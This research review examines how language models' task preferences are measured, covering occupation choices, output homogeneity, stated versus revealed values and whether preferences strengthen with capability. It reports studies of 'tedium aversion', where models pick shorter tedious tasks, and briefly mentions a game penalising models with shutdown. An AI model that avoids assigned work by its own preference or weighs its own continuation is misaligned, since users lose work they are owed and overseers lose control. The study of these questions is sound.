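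One such feature is length, which could mean the length of the request or the amount of work it describes. Even the amount of work is hard to measure. Patwardhan and colleagues report a median of 5 hours for an expert to complete one of the public tasks, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value of AI systems per unit of energy, gives a median of 2.34 hours. In their experiment on task length, Wang and colleagues found that models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. If real-estate tasks involve more routine processing of records, the same tendency could put the sector last.

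Missing files could also affect which sectors models prefer. About two-thirds of GDPval tasks need at least one reference file. Models did not receive these files but still had to begin work on the task they chose, so they might reasonably have chosen tasks they could start properly. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed context from the requests, cutting them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to figure out what was missing. A sector whose tasks depend heavily on files could therefore rank low for this practical reason alone.

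The sector results give little support to another possible explanation, that models choose the tasks they expect to do well. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models came close to matching experts in Retail Trade, which models in the preference experiment tended to avoid. Anthropic's models also tended to choose harder tasks in the company's own experiment. The retail comparison is imperfect because only one model, OpenAI's o3, appears in both studies, and the GDPval graders judged finished work produced with the reference files. Models could also be wrong about which tasks they would do well.

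The most plausible alternative explanation is probably that models like technical work in general, which would raise the score of any sector with many technical tasks. Software development and engineering tasks are clearly technical, and so are some tasks in medicine and finance.

Other studies show that features of a task can have a large effect on choice. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), models had to say whether they would prefer to perform a harmful task or a harmless one. They chose the harmless task in all 1,200 scored trials. This shows that one feature can completely determine a choice, though harm can't explain much of the GDPval ranking because few professional tasks are harmful.

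*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on more ordinary tasks. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs drawn from 6,000 tasks, including mathematics, coding and fiction, and used the choices to score each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's score from the model's internal activity as it reads the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On a topic left out of the probe's training, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. Much of what makes a task attractive to these models therefore seems to be the same across topics. If this also holds for GDPval, a model could rank software above real estate without having a separate preference about either.

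The same study also suggests that preferences depend on more than the content of the task. A probe that used a separate text-encoding model, which represents the content but not the first model's attitude to it, predicted preferences less accurately than one that used the first model's internal activity. Gilg and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models represent how favourable a task is to them. The difference could also be because a model's own internal activity contains more detail about the task.

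A better experiment would vary occupation and content independently, much as Kumar and colleagues varied who benefits from a task. For example, a researcher could write two tasks, a script that finds errors in customer records and a letter announcing a price rise, and set each one in both a property management firm and a software company. The scores below are invented.

| Task | Property management | Software company |
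|---|---|---|
| Script to find errors | +90 | +110 |
| Letter about a price rise | −110 | −90 |

Moving a task from property management to software adds 20 points, while replacing the letter with the script adds 200. GDPval mostly pairs each job with its typical tasks, in this case the letter at the property firm and the script at the software company. Comparing only those two would show a gap of 220 points, and readers would naturally attribute all of it to the occupation.

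The full experiment would use many tasks and occupations. For each task, the researcher would write short and long requests that involve the same amount of work, and versions with and without a necessary file. To measure expected success, each model would estimate, in a separate session, the chance that an expert would accept its work. Every pair would appear in both orders. The researcher could then fit one number for each occupation and one for each feature, as Wang and colleagues did for the features of questions. If the differences between occupations nearly disappeared, the original ranking mostly reflected these features of the tasks rather than a preference for certain occupations.

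Detecting an effect as small as 20 points would take more than a thousand trials per model, which is affordable because all the model calls in Wang and colleagues' study cost about $800. A cheaper first step would be to check whether a request's length or number of reference files predicts its score in their published data. *Joules-to-GDP* also describes 83 new tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval does not cover. These could be used to test whether the pattern extends to other jobs, but missing files would be an even bigger problem because the median new task has six reference files, compared with one in GDPval.

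### The O*NET interest study

An earlier study, *The Career Interests of Large Language Models* (Hua, Cheng and Zhu, 2024), gave four models the short form of the Interest Profiler, a US Department of Labor test for people choosing a career. Test-takers rate how much they would like each of 60 activities, such as building kitchen cabinets, on a five-point scale. Their ratings produce scores for six types of work: realistic (practical and manual), investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional (mostly office routine). GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5, ERNIE 3.5 and Spark 3.5 each rated every activity 20 times.

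Social, artistic and investigative work were the top three types for all four models, but the strength of the preference varied. Gemini 1.5 averaged 4.46 for artistic work and 2.72 for conventional work, while GPT-3.5's averages ranged only from 3.27 to 3.92. One model, ERNIE, no longer preferred social and artistic work when tested in Chinese.

The researchers also had the models rate their own competence at the same activities. Three of the four rated themselves most competent at conventional work, and the fourth put it second, although it was among the types of work that interested them least. Across all the activities, the models' interest barely correlated with how competent they rated themselves (−0.06) or how competent human experts rated them (−0.01). This is some further evidence that models don't simply prefer what they expect to do well, but these models were older and could not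 actually carry out the activities.

These results are hard to compare with the GDPval ranking. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a human, and when it declined to answer, they repeated the question until it gave a rating. The scores may therefore describe the human it was playing. Playing a role can change preferences a great deal. When Gilg and colleagues told a model to adopt an evil persona, its task scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with its scores as an ordinary assistant. The questionnaire also measures stated preference, and none of its six types corresponds neatly to a GDPval sector.

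### Preferring a job and recommending it

Career advice is about the user's prospects, so a bias in it may be unrelated to which tasks the model would choose for itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked lists of five suggestions in several areas of life. Artificial intelligence appeared in 61% of the career lists. The researchers do not call this a bias in itself, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such a list.

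They found clearer evidence of bias in salary estimates. They took 495 pairs of closely matched jobs, one in AI and one not, and swapped the job titles while leaving the other details unchanged. Giving a job the AI title raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. A model that overestimates AI salaries could recommend AI careers too often even if it had no preference for working on AI tasks. Correcting its salary estimates might change its advice without changing which tasks it chose for itself.

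## How far agreement extends beyond choices between two tasks

In the experiments on questions and job tasks, models chose between two options that researchers supplied. Models that agree on these choices might still differ when they have to come up with their own answers, or when they can use tools to act. Several studies have compared models in other formats, but they don't all measure the same kind of agreement.

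Only similar choices are direct evidence that models share preferences, but they are easy to confuse with similar outputs and similar professed values. Models have similar outputs when they write similar text in response to the same prompt, and similar professed values when they say they care about the same things. They make similar choices when they are offered the same options and pick the same ones. Two models might write nearly identical descriptions of a phone case, although only one of them would choose writing one over fixing a bug. Two others might both choose explaining inflation over recommending a toaster, and then explain it quite differently.

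### Free essays and free time

Wang and colleagues also had each of their 20 models write 20 essays on any topic and in any format or style. The leisure questions came from these essays. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays (84%) as "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19 essays) and "lyrical" (17). The models seldom wrote anything informational or instructive, although most of what they write for users is.

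The models agreed less on topics than on tone. The most common topics were memory (38 essays) and attention (28), together about one essay in six. Llama also sorted the topics, merging similar ones until the list stopped changing or reached a target of 25. If the list ended at 25 topics, an even spread would put 16 essays in each, so memory would be a little over twice as common as expected.

The 84% figure depends on a single annotator, Llama, which was also one of the 20 writers. Llama could use any word for the tone, and if "contemplative" is its usual word for a reflective essay, the label could hide differences that a human reader would notice. The finding that instructive writing was scarce is probably more reliable, because it depends less on the exact label. Wang and colleagues did not collect essays from people, who might also turn reflective when invited to write about anything,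 so it is unclear how unusual the models' essays are.

The models differed more in a separate experiment that let them choose their own activities. Each model had 20 sessions on a fresh virtual computer, with a command line, web search, a tool for reading web pages and a way to stop early. The models were told that they had free time and could do whatever they liked for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set (a fractal) and Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules). GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

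Some of this variation reflects ability. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 often had trouble using the tools and quit early, and a model that can't get a script to run is unlikely to draw fractals. Across the 20 models, the number of tool calls per session correlated with capability at 0.65, and stronger models made more mathematical pictures while weaker ones did more browsing. But ability doesn't explain the difference between GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have the same score on the capability index.

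In the sessions, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also settled on the same unusual activity, even though they come from rival companies. Wang and colleagues do not report a correlation between models for the sessions, so it is hard to say how far agreement fell compared with the forced choices. The two experiments used different prompts as well as different tools. One prompt was an instruction to write, and the other was an instruction to do whatever the model liked, which leaves more room for models to differ even without a command line.

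### Similar outputs

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured output similarity on a larger scale. They gave models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For the 25 models in their main results, the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some responses shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

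These numbers are difficult to interpret without knowing how similar two substantively different answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those were mostly answers to different requests. Any two descriptions of an iPhone case will score well above that because both must mention iPhones and cases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the reported homogeneity comes from this effect. They also dispute the best-known example, in which the models' metaphors about time seemed to fall into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. When they labelled what each response compared time to, the labels did not match those two clusters. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish that models' outputs are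 homogeneous, but they do not claim that the outputs are diverse.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for single words. The current version, from October 2026, covers 105 models and 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered nearly every prompt eight times, and two answers counted as the same only if the words matched, apart from minor differences such as plurals and spelling variants. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. Agreement was much lower in others. For example, the most common virtue, "honesty", made up only 23% of the answers in its category.

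To compare models, Parikh scores each answer by how surprising it is given what all the other models said:

surprisal = −log₂((c + 1) / (N + V))

Here c is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is their total number of answers, and V is the number of distinct answers. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would be infinitely surprising. An answer that makes up about half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up about a sixteenth scores 4 bits. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most conventional answers, averaging 1.00 bits over all prompts, and Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the least conventional, averaging 5.30. Country of origin made almost no difference, with models from the leading American labs averaging 1.54 bits and models from Chinese labs averaging 1.59.

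This is strong evidence that models give the same answers, but weak evidence that they have the same preferences, because a model told to "name a tree" is not being asked which tree it would choose. Someone asked to name a tool may say "hammer" because it comes to mind first, even if they would rather be given a drill. The agreement can also depend on small changes in wording. "Diamond" made up 30% of answers when models were asked for a gemstone, and 88% when a smaller group of 44 models was asked for a precious stone. If these answers reflected a preference for diamonds over sapphires, a synonym should not change them that much.

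### Professed values and hypothetical choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared professed values with choices in ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. They measured professed values with a standard psychological questionnaire. Each model rated how well 40 short descriptions fit it, and the ratings gave scores for ten broad values, such as security, benevolence and power. To measure choices, they took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write possible actions, each intended to express one of the ten values. They turned these into 15,000 multiple-choice questions with four actions each, and counted how often a model's answers matched each value.

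The models agreed more closely in their choices than in their professed values. On the multiple-choice questions, the value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00. On the questionnaire, most pairs correlated above 0.85, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.70 with the others. The "divergent action" in the paper's subtitle refers to the gap between what a model professes and what it chooses, which correlated at only 0.32 on average, rather than to differences between models. This gap is therefore much the same across the models.

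The near-perfect correlation overstates how often two models pick the same answer, because it compares totals. If one model chooses the benevolent action on one question and the secure action on the next, and another model does the reverse, their totals are identical. The choices are also about what somebody else should do. In one question, a separated mother complains that her son's father is taking the boy to his new partner's house without consulting her. The options include insisting on being consulted about all such plans and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. A model could pick the meeting because it is the better advice, without favouring the value that option was written to express. The choices are also stated rather than revealed preferences.

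Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a different mixture of agreement and disagreement. They showed 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (how widely the return varies), and had them answer with a single letter. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Otherwise the model had to trade one against the other. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's value to the model is

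V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means that the model is risk averse, so it will give up some return to reduce risk. All 12 models had a positive β, but the largest was nearly four times the smallest.

A difference of that size can reverse a choice. Suppose the safer portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the riskier one returns 9% with a standard deviation of 30%. The table shows the formula's results for the models with the lowest and highest β. The calculation also uses Buchanan and Foster's estimate of how strongly a difference in value affects each model's choice.

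| Model | β | Value of safer portfolio | Value of riskier portfolio | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 4.6 | 6.0 | Riskier, 60% of the time |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 3.6 | −2.2 | Safer, 64% of the time |

Both models are risk averse, yet they favour opposite portfolios. A study that reported only that all models are risk averse, or only that they make different investment choices, would give a misleading impression of how far models agree. The same caution applies to the rank correlations for the Quora questions.

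### What a human baseline adds

Unlike the Quora experiment, two of these studies compare models with people. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first example each American undergraduate gave in surveys that asked them to list examples of a category. Huang and colleagues gave their questionnaire and a sample of their multiple-choice questions to people living in the United States, and included the 47 who passed enough attention checks.

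| Comparison | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving the most common answer (Parikh, 20 categories) | 69% | 36% |
| The same, with one vote per model (14 categories) | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of different answers (14 categories) | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Correlation between two value profiles (Huang and colleagues, multiple choice) | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.79 to 0.98 |

The single-word results are convincing because the gap remains when each model gets one vote, as each student did. Wenger and Kenett (2025) reached a similar conclusion with creativity tests in *We're Different, We're the Same*. According to Parikh's summary, models' responses were far more similar to each other than people's were. In one exception, 66% of the students asked for a country named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and more often said Japan, France or Canada. People sometimes agree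 because they share a circumstance that models lack.

The contrast in value profiles is harder to interpret because some of the apparent variety among people is noise. Each person answered about 107 questions, so chance would typically move the share of answers matching a given value by about 3 percentage points. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time. Most of the models answered 75,000 questions, counting five versions of the prompt, so their sampling error is negligible. Scoring each model on 107 questions would make the comparison fairer.

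A human baseline can also show whether models agree with people as well as with each other. In Huang and colleagues' study, the profile averaged over all human participants correlated with the models' average at 0.99. This suggests that the models largely share the choices people make on average, perhaps because some of the actions are plainly better advice. But models and students had the same most common answer in only 5 of Parikh's 14 categories, so a common human answer does not explain all of the models' agreement there.

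### Agreement in words and in actions

Models agreed almost perfectly on the Reddit questions but diverged when choosing portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's experiment. Acting cannot explain this difference, because in both cases the models only gave an answer. They chose a portfolio by writing one letter, and no money moved. Wang and colleagues nonetheless cite the experiment, along with their own tool sessions, to suggest something like the view that models agree in words and differ in actions.

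The tool sessions are therefore the main remaining evidence that models diverge when they act, but this evidence is limited because the models differed in ability, the prompt was different, and there is no agreement score. The job tasks provide some support, because models agreed only moderately about sectors. However, the work on those tasks was also text, and models agreed much more about the Quora questions, which they also had to answer.

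The evidence that models agree in what they say is much stronger. Models from different companies give the same short answers far more often than people do, and they make similar choices in many hypothetical situations, though less so when they must weigh one good against another. Researchers mostly haven't tested whether models would also use tools for the same ends. A direct test would give every model the same forced choices between activities from the free sessions, such as drawing a fractal or reading astronomy news, and have it carry out the one it picks. If GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still chose differently, that would be good evidence of different preferences. If they made the same choices, the free sessions would show only that the models come up with different activities first when nobody supplies the options.

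## Whether preferences become stronger with capability

Preference strength is how firmly a model chooses between options, and it can differ even between models that rank the options in the same order. Both main studies found that more capable models have stronger preferences, but the size of the trend is uncertain, and some of it may come from changes that have little to do with preference.

### How to measure strength

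Strength is the average distance of a model's choice probabilities from 50/50:

S = mean of |p − 0.5| over all pairs

Here p is the probability that the model picks a given option in a pair. Strength is 0 if the model is indifferent between the options in every pair, and 0.5 if it always makes the same choice within each pair. The table applies the formula to the three hypothetical tasks used earlier to explain Elo points.

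| Pair | Lead, Elo points | p | Distance from 0.5 | Distance if every lead doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program against contract | 200 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Contract against guest list | 100 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Program against guest list | 300 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Average (S) | | | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Doubling the leads raises the strength from 0.25 to 0.38 without changing the ranking.

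Wang and colleagues calculate p from their fitted Bradley-Terry scores, after removing the position term, and average over the pairs the model saw. Mazeika and colleagues use the observed share of a model's 20 answers to each pair. They report "confidence", which is 0.5 + S, so 90% confidence is a strength of 0.4.

### Confidence in stated preferences

Mazeika and colleagues found that average confidence rose with accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.87. GPT-4o's confidence was 90.3%, compared with 58.7% for a simulated chooser that answered A or B at random.

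Confidence counts a deviation from an even split in either direction as a preference, so a random chooser scores above 50% on average. Twenty coin flips produce exactly ten heads only about 18% of the time, and the number of heads differs from ten by 1.76 on average, or 8.8% of the flips. The expected score is therefore 58.8%, almost exactly what the simulation gave, so confidence just under 60% is no evidence of preference.

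A model that always answers "A" scores lower than the random chooser, because with ten trials in each order it picks each option exactly ten times and scores 50%. Mazeika and colleagues also report that order effects become rarer in larger models. If weak models often answer by position, their confidence will be low whatever they prefer, and it will rise as position bias declines. Unless order effects are a sign of indifference, some of the rise in confidence is due to this decline in bias.

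Mazeika and colleagues interpret rising confidence as growing "completeness", a term from decision theory. This seems to fit poorly with their own definition, under which preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. An agent indifferent between a kayak and a coffee mug therefore has a complete preference about them. Rising confidence shows only that models are less often near 50/50. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that confidence alone cannot show whether the preferences are coherent.

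### Strength in revealed preferences

Wang and colleagues also found that preferences were stronger in more capable models when models had to start on the question or task they chose. Preference strength correlated with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for job tasks. They repeated the analysis with six other measures, including release date, which is a rough stand-in for capability. They also calculated the strength of preferences between whole question categories and between whole sectors.

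| Measure | Questions | Question categories | Job tasks | Sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena rating | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| LMArena rating, adjusted for style | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (16 models) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond (15 models) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Release date | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

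All 24 correlations are positive, so the trend does not depend on the choice of index. However, the indexes provide much weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would, because they rank the same models in similar orders. The Intelligence Index's rank correlations with the others range from 0.75 to 0.97.

Among questions, the trend is clearly weaker for categories (the six correlations average 0.50) than for single questions (0.73). Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to there being fewer categories than questions. Another possibility is that more capable models have stronger preferences between particular questions, but not much stronger preferences between types of question. For job tasks, the two levels hardly differ (0.59 and 0.57).

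By a rough calculation, a model that chose between questions by flipping a coin would still have a fitted strength of about 0.15. The reason is the same as for the random chooser's confidence. Each question was compared with only nine others, so luck alone would typically move its score by about 100 Elo points. Wang and colleagues do not report this baseline. It would not create a trend by itself, because every model faced the same number of comparisons, but it makes the absolute values hard to interpret.

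### Tedium aversion

Averages over hundreds of pairs don't show which preferences are getting stronger. Wang and colleagues tracked one preference in detail, which they call tedium aversion. A model is tedium-averse if it picks the shorter version of a task more often for tedious work than for creative work with the same output length.

The models chose between amounts of work on six types of task. The tedious ones were converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, inventing comic expansions of acronyms and writing one-sentence metaphors. Each trial offered a choice between n and 2n items of one type. For most types, the choices ranged from 5 or 10 items up to 80 or 160. Metaphors take more words each, so their choices ranged from 1 or 2 up to 16 or 32. Each model made 30 choices at each of five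 scales, or 150 per type.

For each model and type, the researchers fitted a curve

P(shorter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₂T)))

where T is the average number of tokens that the model writes for the shorter version, and a and b are fitted numbers. They averaged the curve over the middle 80% of the model's range of lengths, then subtracted the result for creative tasks from the result for tedious ones. Suppose a model picks the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious work and 30% for creative work. Its gap is 0.5. A model that simply dislikes long answers might pick the shorter version 80% of the time for both, and its gap would be zero.

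The gap grew with capability. Its correlation with the Intelligence Index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 among the nine that do not reason. The second result has a p-value of 0.10, so unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least this large about one time in ten. The other two models, which reason adaptively, were too few to analyse. When Wang and colleagues dropped each model family in turn from the pooled data, the correlation was weakest without Google's Gemini models, at 0.49.

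More capable non-reasoning models mainly chose shorter tedious tasks, while more capable reasoning models chose both shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones. Wang and colleagues find the growth surprising because developers train reasoning models to write more tokens, and stronger models tended to write longer essays when free to write anything.

Position bias could exaggerate the trend. Random ordering stops the bias from favouring either length, but the fitted curve has no position term, so the bias still pulls both percentages towards 50%. If the model in the example above answered by position in half of its trials, its 80% and 30% would become 65% and 40%, and its gap would halve. Weaker models are often more biased, so their gaps would shrink the most. Position bias is probably not the whole explanation, because the trend is at least as clear among reasoning models, which generally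 have smaller position biases in the other experiments.

Models may also prefer shorter tasks because they are more likely to complete them without a mistake. A model that converts 99.5% of temperatures correctly would get a list of 80 entirely right 67% of the time and a list of 160 only 45% of the time. Developers often reward models for verifiably correct answers, and this training might lead a model to choose the shorter list. This explanation would not apply to writing metaphors, which has no correct answer. Wang and colleagues released the models' responses, so other researchers could check whether tedium aversion is largest in the tasks and models with the most errors.

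*Social Priors* does not reproduce the finding. Kumar and colleagues used the same forced-choice method, but their tasks differ in who benefits rather than in how tedious they are. They also tested two models of about the same size, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, so their results cannot show whether any preference grows with capability. The evidence for tedium aversion therefore still appears to come from one study.

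### How much 20 models can show

A correlation from 20 models is imprecise. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert back. For r = 0.51:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.51 / 0.49) = 0.563

standard error = 1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √17 = 0.243

0.563 ± 1.96 × 0.243 = 0.087 to 1.038

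Converting these limits back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) gives an interval of 0.09 to 0.78. The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one. The table gives intervals for the other correlations, calculated the same way.

| Result | Models | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength on questions | 20 | 0.51 | 0.09 to 0.78 |
| Strength on job tasks | 20 | 0.55 | 0.14 to 0.80 |
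| Tedium gap, always reasoning | 9 | 0.83 | 0.37 to 0.96 |
| Tedium gap, not reasoning | 9 | 0.58 | −0.14 to 0.90 |
| Confidence in stated preferences | 23 | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

The tedium intervals overlap so much that the trend could easily be equally strong in both groups.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the models are independent. Wang and colleagues tested four models from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and three from Google. Models from one company share data, staff and training methods, so a result for Sonnet 4.6 adds less information if we already have one for Sonnet 4.5. If each of the ten companies counted as a single observation, the interval around 0.51 would run from −0.18 to 0.86. The correct width is presumably somewhere between these two extremes. The result from Mazeika and colleagues has the same problem, since most of the models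 they list are versions of Llama or Qwen, but it is strong enough that it would probably still hold with a smaller effective sample.

### Capability, age and training

Even a precise correlation would not show that capability strengthens preferences, because other things change along with capability. Release date predicts preference strength on questions slightly better (0.62) than the Intelligence Index does (0.51). With so few models, that difference means little, but the data cannot separate the effect of being more capable from the effect of being newer. Newer models have had different post-training, and some of their training text was written by or about earlier models.

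Reasoning is just as hard to separate from capability. Of the models Wang and colleagues tested, the six lowest on the Intelligence Index all answer without reasoning, and the six highest all reason, either always or adaptively. Reasoning might make choices firmer by itself, for example because a model that lists the merits of two tasks finds the same advantages each time. Wang and colleagues separate the models by reasoning mode for tedium aversion but not for overall preference strength. A better test would run one model with reasoning on and off, keeping the company, release date and most of the training the same.

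*Social Priors* is more informative about post-training than about tedium. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on different sets of documents. Documents about exploitative users nearly erased the model's preference for helping the user, but it still performed about as well on benchmarks as the copies trained on other documents. A developer can therefore change the strength of a preference considerably without making the model much more or less capable. The result was less clear in OLMo and concerns only one preference, but it makes post-training a credible explanation for differences between commercial models.

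Lapses, in which a model answers at random, could also produce the trend, because neither study distinguishes them from weak preferences. If a model that would otherwise choose its preferred option 95% of the time lapses in 40% of trials, it chooses that option 77% of the time, and its measured preference strength falls from 0.45 to 0.27.

### Strength and consistency

Another weakness of fitted strength as a measure of how much a model favours one option is that it can be low even when the model is decisive on every pair. Suppose a model always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. Its fitted scores lie far apart, so its strength is high. If it instead always chose C over A, with its other choices unchanged, every option would win and lose equally often, so the fitted scores would be equal and the strength would be zero. The confidence measure of Mazeika and colleagues, which uses the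 raw choices, would be 100% in both cases.

Wang and colleagues also showed each model each pair only once, so they could not observe how often it would repeat a choice. Instead, they predicted p from how well the model's choices fit together across pairs. A model whose choices fit a single ranking better will therefore seem to have stronger preferences, so the rise in strength is not independent of the rise in consistency they also report.

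Neither measure captures intensity in the everyday sense. Both studies ran their main experiments at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's output. For a model that answers with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles the lead of every option, including the position term. This would raise the strength in the first table from 0.25 to 0.38, but it would not mean that the model cares more about writing programs. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, but a correlation would not detect a change that multiplied all the utilities by the same factor.

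Fine-tuning can have a similar effect because it sometimes makes a model's outputs less varied. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem, known as mode collapse, in its review of earlier work. If newer models are more repetitive in general, their choices will be too. Researchers could check this by measuring how decisive the same models are in choices that hardly matter, such as which of two random numbers to pick. If decisiveness rises just as fast in those choices, the rise probably reflects outputs becoming less varied in general.

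Choice frequencies alone cannot show how strong a preference is. Someone who picks tea over coffee every morning may still refuse to pay a penny more for it. Strength would be easier to measure by how much a model gives up to get what it prefers. According to Wang and colleagues, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models play a game in which earning the maximum number of points carried a penalty, such as shutdown. A similar experiment could measure how many extra temperatures a model would convert to get the creative task it prefers.

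### Tests with a neutral option

Forced choice removes the easiest way for a model to express a weak preference. In one of their best-known results, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how much forced choice affects this result. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from every pair of the countries in the original study, in both orders, using two rating scales. The four-point scale made the model favor one side, and the five-point scale added a "No preference" option in the middle.

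On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On the five-point scale, which let it be neutral, it chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons, so the measured strength of its preferences between countries fell to zero. Yet GPT-4o was among the most capable models in the original study, and its average confidence on the general set of outcomes was above 90%.

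It's less clear which answer reflects the model's disposition. Developers train assistants to treat people equally, so "No preference" may just be the answer GPT-4o was trained to give about the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny ranking nationalities if asked directly, and they argue that a pattern across many forced choices reveals preferences hidden by that denial. But very slight leanings can also produce a pattern when the model has to choose. GPT-4o at least doesn't keep to the ranking when it can give a neutral answer. The test also used a rating scale instead of a choice between two letters, so the neutral option wasn't the only change from the original experiment.

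Models don't always take the neutral option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of answers, with the option of calling a tie. It called a tie in only 3.9% of cases, whereas 59.8% of the pairs tied when it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, one answer was better, and GPT-5 picked it 78.5% of the time when comparing the two directly. Direct comparison can thus reveal real differences that separate ratings miss. However, GPT-5 was judging quality, and one answer was often better, whereas there is no comparable standard for which of two Quora questions a model should prefer.

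Evidence from people suggests that forced choice might hide indifference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, the site behind the LMArena ratings, where users may declare a tie between two models. Ties were most common when the models were closely matched, and including them reduced the estimated margins. Suppose a language model picks A in 36 trials, B in 24 and "no preference" in 40. Ignoring the neutral answers gives A a win rate of 60%. Counting each neutral answer as half a win for each side gives 56%, so the strength of the preference, measured as the distance from 50%, falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties as early as 1967, so the mathematics doesn't require studies to leave out a "no preference" option.

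A result near 50/50 can mean either indifference or conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes the two, describing conflict as a case where competing priorities favour different options. A model might find a medical question both useful and risky, and choose it half the time depending on which consideration prevails. Its measured preference strength on that pair would be zero even though neither consideration is weak. Forced choice would then understate how much is at stake in the model's choice.

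The neutral-option tests on language models described here each used one model, so they can't show whether neutrality declines with capability. Adding a "no preference" option to the Quora pairs would test this. A model that chose it could be given one of the two questions at random, so it would still have to answer one. If more capable models also chose the neutral option less often, the trend toward stronger preferences would be much more convincing.

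### Evidence from single model families

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. Anthropic's system cards report task preferences for successive Claude models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Opus 4.6 and Mythos cover five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These describe what the models favour, not how firmly they choose. Claude Sonnet 5 lacks the earlier aversion to cold or contemptuous requests, which is a small counterexample to the idea that preferences generally grow stronger. If Anthropic published the average distance from 50/50 for each Claude model on the same pairs of tasks, readers could compare preference strength across generations.

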